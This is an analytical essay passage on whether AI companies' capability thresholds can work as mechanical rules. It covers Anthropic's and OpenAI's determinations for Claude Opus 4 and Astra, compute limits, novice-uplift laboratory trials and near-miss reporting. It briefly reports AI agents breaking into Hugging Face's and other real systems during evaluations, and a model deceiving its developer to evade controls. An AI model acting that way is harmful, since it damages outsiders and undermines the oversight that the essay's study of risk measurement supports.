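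Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified tests in advance, and a model with a certain ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint," which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not directly require stronger safeguards. It also replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

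### Why the test results were ambiguous

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Its models did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the scores were not convincing evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

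A trial can easily be inconclusive, as an invented example shows. A company sets its threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate at a laboratory task. It tests 50 novices without the model, of whom 10 succeed, and 50 with the model, of whom 13 succeed. The rise is six points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 22. The company therefore can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold. To reduce the margin to four points, it would need about 850 novices in each group.

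Uncertain results make a threshold hard to apply correctly, but a company could still apply it mechanically by deciding in advance how to treat them. It could add safeguards only if the whole range of plausible effects is above 10 points, whenever the best estimate is above 10, or unless the whole range is below 10. In the example, only the last rule would require safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to that rule by requiring a case that the model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, but it did not define the phrase. OpenAI's biology threshold has a more basic gap because, as AI Lab Watch notes, it isn't clear whether a model has to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

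### What a mechanical rule would have returned

In the companies' published decisions, much depends on how they treat doubt. The table compares six of these decisions with two simple rules, one under which the company acts only if danger is proven and one under which it acts unless safety is proven.

| Model and subject | What the company decided | If safeguards require proof that the model reached the threshold | If safeguards apply unless the company proves it did not |
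|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4, biological and chemical weapons, May 2025** | Added safeguards because it could not rule the threshold out | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| **ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry, July 2025** | Treated the model as High | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026** | Treated the model as High | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
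| **Claude Opus 4.6, AI research, February 2026** | Found that the model had not crossed the threshold | No new safeguards | Depends on the standard of proof |
| **Astra, cybersecurity, August 7, 2026** | Could not rule out Critical | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| **Astra, cybersecurity, September 1, 2026** | Rated the model Critical | Depends on the reading of "many" systems | Safeguards |

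In four of the six cases, the two rules lead to opposite conclusions from the same test results. The companies mostly acted as the more cautious rule would have required.

Claude Opus 4 is the case that most resembles following a rule. Anthropic's policy required an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. When the company could no longer make one, it activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. People still had to judge whether the argument was good enough, but the policy specified what to do if it wasn't.

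OpenAI's two High ratings were precautions, since the company had no definitive evidence that either model met the description of High. It expected the cybersecurity rating well before it had the model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported this in December, about two months before GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI later described as the first model it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity. Treating a model as High protects the public without waiting for proof, but OpenAI never has to decide whether the model really was High, so nobody can later check whether its judgment was right.

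Anthropic handled doubt differently in AI research. The threshold in force in February 2026 concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." One source of evidence was its own staff's opinion of what the model could do in their work. Anthropic didn't want to rely on such assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which partly met the requirement for models that cross the threshold.

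Staff who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses. They also work for the company that a positive finding would burden, and a few office conversations could make their answers more similar. Anthropic could use the same opinions mechanically, for example by asking 20 researchers separately and counting the threshold as crossed if at least five say that the model could replace a junior colleague. Experts would still have chosen the cutoff of five, but the company could no longer choose it after seeing the replies.

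Anthropic has since tried to base this threshold on a measurement. Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. The second condition requires progress at double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose AI systems used to improve ninefold a year, but would now improve only threefold a year without automated research. If automated research keeps the pace at ninefold, it has doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress also make ninefold. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic intends this, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps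 accelerating. But someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

### Astra

The best-documented determination concerns Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says the company concluded the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The threshold therefore affected a valuable product, but it gave less guidance on what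 the safeguards should be. AI Lab Watch had noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

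OpenAI's first piece of evidence was Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

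A clerk applying the wording literally could not have decided from the published evidence whether the threshold was met. That evidence concerns a browser and an operating system, and the clerk could not tell whether those count as "many" systems or whether the flaws covered "all severity levels." OpenAI's summary also describes attacks "without a person guiding each step," which is slightly looser than "without human intervention." The company may have had more evidence than it published, and if it stretched the wording, it did so in the cautious direction. Still, people reached the conclusion by judging the evidence as a whole.

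In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model whose predecessor had been rated High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A mechanical rule could count such attacks, but whoever wrote it would have to decide in advance whether attacks on 948 flaws in one kernel qualify as attacks on many systems.

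OpenAI released Astra on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after it first suspected that the model was Critical. The framework allowed this because OpenAI believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch had criticized this phrase in 2025 because the framework gives no level of assurance and the phrase would fit any level of danger. In one of OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and monitors might stop many of the rest, but OpenAI had not set a figure that would count as sufficient. So even a fully mechanical capability threshold would have left the decision to release Astra to judgment.

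### Compute limits and benchmark scores

Some triggers do work almost automatically. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a limit of 10²⁶. For the usual kind of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

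*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of text it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion values on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European limit. Training it on 20 trillion pieces takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. Two officials with the same records will get the same answer, and the developer can get it before spending any money on training.

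A training-compute limit is a mechanical rule, like the single-variable cut-offs in Grove's review, but researchers had compared all of those cut-offs with outcomes. Lawmakers chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as round numbers that would cover the largest models, and nobody has fitted either figure to records of harm.

The limits also become worse measures of ability as training methods improve. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is training becoming three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model just under the European limit would be about as capable as one that had needed nearly nine times the limit two years earlier. Officials would still agree on which models exceed the limit, but the limit would correspond to a higher level of ability. The number of operations also doesn't depend on what the model learned, so a model trained on virology counts the same as one trained on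 novels.

A benchmark score measures ability more directly. In its 2024 policy, the coding company Magic promised to put in place a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. xAI's August 2025 risk management policy uses scores as conditions for release. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true.

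These rules leave much less to argue about than a standard like "meaningful assistance." But skill at programming puzzles is only loosely related to the ability to help with a weapon, and a model could be dishonest 49 percent of the time on MASK and still pass. xAI's question test also measures whether the model refuses, so a dangerous model with good safeguards and a harmless model could get the same score. That is reasonable in a rule about release, but the company couldn't use the score to decide how closely to guard the model against theft.

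Benchmarks also become outdated. ExploitBench could no longer distinguish Astra from a still more capable model, and OpenAI did not fully trust the score. A company bound to ExploitBench would have had to keep using it. Because OpenAI's staff had discretion, they could write a better test within weeks, but they could also have chosen an easier one.

OpenAI's proposal to base industry-wide thresholds partly on perplexity has similar strengths and weaknesses. The company accepts in *People must remain in control of the future* that interpreting the results will take some judgment. InfoCom adds that the limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced.

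Automatic triggers are more useful for deciding which models need a closer look than for deciding which are dangerous. If a compute limit flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests. Missing a harmful model just under the limit is worse, so the limit should be low and revised often. Such a limit would be an expert-written rule that triggers an expert's judgment, which is roughly how Anthropic's fourfold rule worked.

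### Revisions

AI companies write their own policies and can revise them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found a few small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The policy also set a safety margin, meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold, but in one area the tests were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility. It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

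In both cases Anthropic had broken a rule and then relaxed it. Its reasons for relaxing the rules were sensible, since quarterly deadlines had led staff to rush tests instead of improving them, and nobody could predict the margin with confidence. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company also narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

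Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic says it made the change because ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, governments had shown little interest in AI safety, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements by itself. On the last point, it cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible."

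Anthropic's July 2026 policy keeps a narrower commitment to pause. Anthropic will delay development if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safeguards. Anthropic judges for itself whether each condition holds, and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

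Some revisions tightened the policy. Version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. Between February and July, the threshold for new biological weapons became stricter about damage but looser about what a model must be able to do. In February it covered weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and by July comparable damage was enough. But the February threshold required only that a model significantly help an attacker, while the July one requires that it stand in for a scarce world-leading specialist.

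OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations. The April 2025 version instead calls for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. AI Lab Watch calls this change weaker but more honest, since OpenAI had ignored the original promise. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system, as long as OpenAI remains the more protective of the two.

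OpenAI announced its August 2026 rewrite for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical to the company in 2023. OpenAI also said that developing and testing a model internally had become riskier, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. The July breach of Hugging Face supports this explanation. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, its highest level, was not involved in the breach, so the agents responsible ran on one or more models that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

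These revisions could reflect learning from experience. Ohlin had to correct the Illinois parole table every year, and a company that kept its 2023 wording unchanged would be ignoring what it had learned since. Some of OpenAI's changes were also burdensome. It stopped part of its training for two weeks and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. Companies have also slowed down when no threshold clearly required it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

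They could also be a return to discretion as soon as a rule becomes inconvenient. The judges in Goldberg's study did worse when they could override his formula, and American judges' sentences diverged again once the sentencing guidelines became advisory. Both groups probably thought they had good reasons in each case. An AI company has a further motive to find such reasons, because a pause costs it money and may end its lead over competitors.

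Learning is the more convincing explanation for Anthropic's changes to its tests, because the company described specific ways the old procedures had failed. It is a less convincing explanation for giving up the unconditional pledge to pause. Slow governments and expensive safeguards would make a pause hard to carry out, but they are not evidence that a model above the threshold is safer than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic's main defense is that the world could end up less safe if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued. That may be true, though the company itself wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen." It gave up the pledge because of a prediction about its competitors, and it had no more outcome data for that prediction than for the thresholds.

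Outsiders could judge future revisions more easily if companies applied the old and new wording to the same model and published both results. It would be hard to dismiss a revision as an excuse if it didn't change the result for any current model, but one that exempted a model about to be released would deserve much closer scrutiny.

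## What outcome data exist for fitting or testing an AI threshold?

Nobody has reported a disaster of the kind the thresholds describe that an AI model helped to cause, so a company that rewrites a threshold cannot check whether the new wording separates models that contributed to such disasters from models that did not. Researchers have therefore collected *surrogate outcomes*, measurable events, such as a novice's success in a laboratory, that stand in for the harm. In 2026 AI agents also broke into real computer systems, which is closer to the harm that the cybersecurity thresholds describe.

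### What it would take to fit a threshold

Burgess could build his parole table because he had records of men with high and low scores, he knew which of them had violated parole, and more than a quarter of the men had. To fit an AI threshold this way, a researcher would need models on both sides of the proposed threshold, a recorded outcome for each, and enough disasters to see how the risk changes with ability.

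A standard method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of harm from a model's test score, *x*:

$$P(\text{harm})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

The researcher chooses *a* and *b* to fit the record, where *b* measures how steeply the risk rises with the score. A company could then set its cut-off at the score where the risk becomes unacceptable. But if no model has caused harm, the best-fitting curve is flat at zero, so the record contains no information about *b* and provides no basis for choosing a cut-off of 30 over one of 90.

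Even a few disasters would not provide enough data to test a threshold. Suppose 1 percent of models below the threshold cause a disaster, compared with 3 percent of models above it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 760 models in each group, including about 30 across both groups that had caused disasters.

### What a record without disasters can show

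A record with no events does at least rule out very high risks. Suppose each of *n* releases has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the bound is about 3 percent per release. At that rate, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within the next 23 releases, so the record is compatible with a risk that hardly anyone would accept. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe.

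Because millions of people use each model, counting users instead of releases gives far more trials and a smaller bound, but it doesn't make future use any safer. With 300 million users and no catastrophe, the bound is one in 100 million per user. At that rate, the next 300 million users would cause three catastrophes on average.

Even the bound of 3 percent is too optimistic, because releases are neither independent nor alike. If the 100 releases were 10 models in 10 versions each, and all versions of a model were safe or dangerous together, there would be only 10 independent trials and the bound would be 26 percent. Later models are also more capable than earlier ones, so a long record of weak models is poor evidence about the next strong one.

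Safeguards also make the record hard to interpret, because a capability threshold concerns what a model could do without them, while the public record comes largely from models that had them. If safeguards stop 90 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, a bound of 3 percent with safeguards corresponds to 30 percent without. The clean record could be due to harmless models or good safeguards, and a company deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to know which.

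Developers still rely somewhat on earlier models' records. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common method, the *relative capability assessment*, in which a developer compares a new model's scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer infers that it is safe too. This is a sensible way to avoid testing every minor model in depth, but the evidence that the older model was safe may consist of an earlier judgment and a period without incident.

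### Novices in a laboratory

The Forum also describes tests that come closer to the harm. A *bottleneck assessment* checks whether a model can remove an obstacle that experts consider important, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. A *threat simulation* compares how successfully people carry out a safe version of a longer part of an attack with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core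 tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants in the first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but so few people succeeded that this estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate it observed without models, it had only about a 36 percent chance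 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

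Participants could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to place safely below its threshold in May 2025. Researchers therefore measured something close to the help that the threshold describes, only months after Anthropic had to make its determination. The result doesn't settle whether the model had reached the threshold, because the interval includes both a 2.6-fold increase in success, which might well be "significant" help, and a 1.2-fold increase, which might not be. Participants could also switch between companies' models, and they didn't have to obtain dangerous materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would.

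The result surprised people who study these risks. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent would complete the core tasks without models and 27 percent with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. The 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent. These groups are small, so their order could be partly luck. But the virologists, like the Leeds clinicians, seem to have been poor at estimating frequencies even in their own field.

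### Why the written tests promised more

The models in the trial did extremely well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026). A company that used this score as its surrogate outcome would have expected the models to help novices much more than Hong and colleagues observed.

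Novices also gain far more from models when the task is written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models to novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar comparison in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus.

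| What the novices did | Estimated effect of access to models | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Written biology tasks (Zhang)** | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| **Writing laboratory instructions (UK AISI)** | 4.7 times the odds of feasible instructions | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| **A typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues)** | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| **The core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues)** | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

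The second row compares odds, which are easy to misread as probabilities. If 40 percent of people could write feasible instructions without a model, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise the share to 76 percent, which is less than double. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the result as almost five times more likely, which would be roughly right only if very few people could do it unaided. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and models, so the drop from 4.16 to 1.42 does not measure how much help is lost between paper and laboratory. The drop is still a strong reason not to treat results on paper as a substitute for results in the laboratory, or the reverse.

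Part of the explanation is that novices don't get as much help from models as they could. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, and novices with models scored 28 percent. Recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, so the novices would have scored higher by copying the models' answers. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used models more were no more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

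The models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method before doing any work by hand. Only 29 people in the model group used both in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished the task. The original analysis had instead counted the 56 people who requested the correct pieces, which gave a completion rate of 21 percent and made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

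The 29 may have been more careful or able than the others, so correct advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 percent. The result still matters for companies' threat models, because if many novices fail because of bad advice rather than poor manual skill, a better chatbot could help them a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are below a threshold.

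Machines could also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot. In three experiments, the robot used them to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. A written test may predict what a model can do with a robot better than it predicts what the model can teach a beginner.

In UK AISI's internal studies, novices with AI models succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer. This counts against the idea that manual work will always stop novices. But to estimate how much the models contributed, we would also need the success rate of similar people without them.

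A low test score can also be misleading. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish the least a model can do, because someone else may find a way to get more out of it. In a test on one kind of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of the flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A threshold of 50 percent would have classified the model as safe based on the first team's result and dangerous based on the second's.

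### Trials of newer models

Two studies published later in 2026 had novices write plans instead of doing laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam model before its launch, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

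A trial of 20 people is too small to support that conclusion. Even if none of the 10 people using Beam had produced a workable plan, the true success rate could be as high as 26 percent. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure how much either added. That comparison might be enough to argue that releasing Beam would make little difference while Kimi K3 is available, but a capability threshold concerns the model's ability itself. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

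A larger study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights goes further toward turning a threshold into a mechanical rule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are relevant and what improvement counts as material. For biology, a participant must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties.

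Some participants planned with a model from the start, and others had only the internet. Part of the second group returned the next day to revise their plans with a model's help, so the researchers could separately measure how much models helped with new plans and with existing ones. Specialists who didn't know which group had written each plan rated the accuracy and completeness of each step and estimated its chance of success. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, although some plans written with models' help in the other areas were rated equivalent to an expert's.

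Such a procedure leaves much less room for judgment after the results arrive than the determinations at OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the specialists' scores are opinions about whether a plan would work, so the surrogate outcome is an expert's prediction. Goldberg's rule had a similar limitation. Gupta and colleagues also require a statistically significant improvement, so a dangerous model will tend to pass if the study has too few participants.

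Laboratory trials avoid the first problem, but they are slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. By METR's count, companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, independently of any model release, and using them to check whether quicker tests predict real success. Companies could then keep using the quick tests between trials with some idea of what the scores mean.

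That would be a start on an actuarial rule, at least for the surrogate outcome. If fitting even one variable takes 15 cases, as Dawes estimated, two trials a year with one model each would take seven and a half years. Testing three models per trial would shorten this to two and a half years, though each model would need enough participants for a useful estimate. People are learning to use models better and the models are changing, so the relation could still shift in the meantime, as it did for the Illinois parole table. METR's co-author also limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse. A company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded if a trial later reveals a danger.

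A rule fitted in this way would predict success in a laboratory, and someone would still have to judge how laboratory success translates into attacks. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that a future trial found 25 percent success with AI models and 5 percent without them. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They thought a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, but they had no series of outbreaks from which to calculate this.

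### Real break-ins as data

Cybersecurity is the area where real outcomes have begun to appear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

OpenAI had not rated the model behind the Hugging Face breach Critical, so the case shows that a model below the highest threshold can harm outsiders before its release. The company may have misjudged the model or set the cut-off too high, but the breach doesn't establish either, because a break-in at one company may fall well short of the attacks that the Critical level describes. Anthropic's cases would be hard to add to the same table, since the companies define and apply their thresholds differently.

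The number of events is itself unclear. METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that about 700 agents took part. They were working together, so counting 700 successful attacks would make the same mistake as counting 10 versions of a model as 10 independent trials. But counting one breach would leave out that hundreds of agents in the test joined in and hundreds did not. Under any sensible definition, there are too few publicly known cases to fit a rule.

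The larger problem is the missing comparison group, the evaluations in which nothing went wrong. Suppose companies report four breaches by models below a threshold and two by models above it. If the lower group went through 1,000 evaluations and the higher group only 100, the breach rates are 0.4 and 2 percent, and the threshold separates the models quite well, although the counts alone make the lower group look more dangerous. A researcher can calculate these rates only if companies also report the evaluations without breaches.

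A breach rate from these evaluations can't simply be applied to public releases, or the reverse, because the conditions differ. Axios notes that models are especially capable of such attacks when testers lower their safeguards. The evaluations also give models unusual freedom and often a reason to attack something, while safeguards may hide what a model can do in the record of public releases. The companies are also the main source of information about what happened in their tests. Anthropic's announcement followed OpenAI's, which suggests that the number of known cases depends partly on who has gone back to check past tests.

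### How near misses could help

Existing laws would capture only part of this record. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but three of its four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in stopped before it hurt anyone might not qualify, even though it could be more informative than a small accident.

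A useful register would cover such *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For each, the company would record the model's earlier test scores, its threshold determination, the safeguards in place, and what stopped the event. The company would also have to report how often it had run similar tests without trouble. Companies may resist, because a candid report could help attackers or attract lawsuits. A confidential register run by a regulator would reduce that problem, though outsiders would have to trust the regulator's summary.

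Nuclear engineers have used near misses to estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to count. For each near miss, they estimate the probability *q* that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. They then add up these probabilities and divide by the number of years, *T*, for which reactors have operated:

$$\text{estimated accident rate}=\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_k}{T}$$

Suppose reactors have run for a total of 500 years without a meltdown, but with three near misses in which the chance of a meltdown was 30, 15 and 5 percent. Those chances add up to half an expected meltdown in 500 years, or one per 1,000 years of operation. The rule of three, which ignores the near misses, gives only an upper bound of about one per 170 years.

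In 1975 the American government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a core meltdown from engineering models and component failure rates, at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1982 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the near-miss method to American reactors' records from 1969 to 1979 and estimated the risk of severe core damage at a few in 1,000, dozens of times higher. Industry analysts argued that this was much too high, and the period did include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. But the two sides were now disagreeing about how close particular events had come to disaster, and both could examine those events.

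AI developers would find the values of *q* much harder to estimate. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail because they have tested and used thousands of them. Nobody has comparable records for the steps between an AI agent's break-in at one company and a catastrophe, so for now experts would estimate the probabilities.

However, near misses can help even without an estimate of how likely an accident is. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water before they found the problem. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake but took much longer to discover it, and part of the core melted. A clear warning about what had gone wrong in Ohio would have been enough for them to avoid this.

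## Can risk models and expert probability estimates replace outcome data?

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a meltdown by splitting an accident into steps and combining the probabilities of each. An AI developer could try the same method on an attack that nobody has yet carried out. If the estimate were reliable, the developer could use it to set a threshold without waiting for a disaster.

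### Working back from an acceptable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that developers start with a risk threshold, as other industries do. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI developer would choose its own risk threshold, model the path from an AI system to the harm, and set its capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

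An invented example shows the arithmetic. The expected number of deaths per year from one kind of biological attack is

$$R=N\times p_{\text{plan}}\times p_{\text{lab}}\times p_{\text{release}}\times H$$

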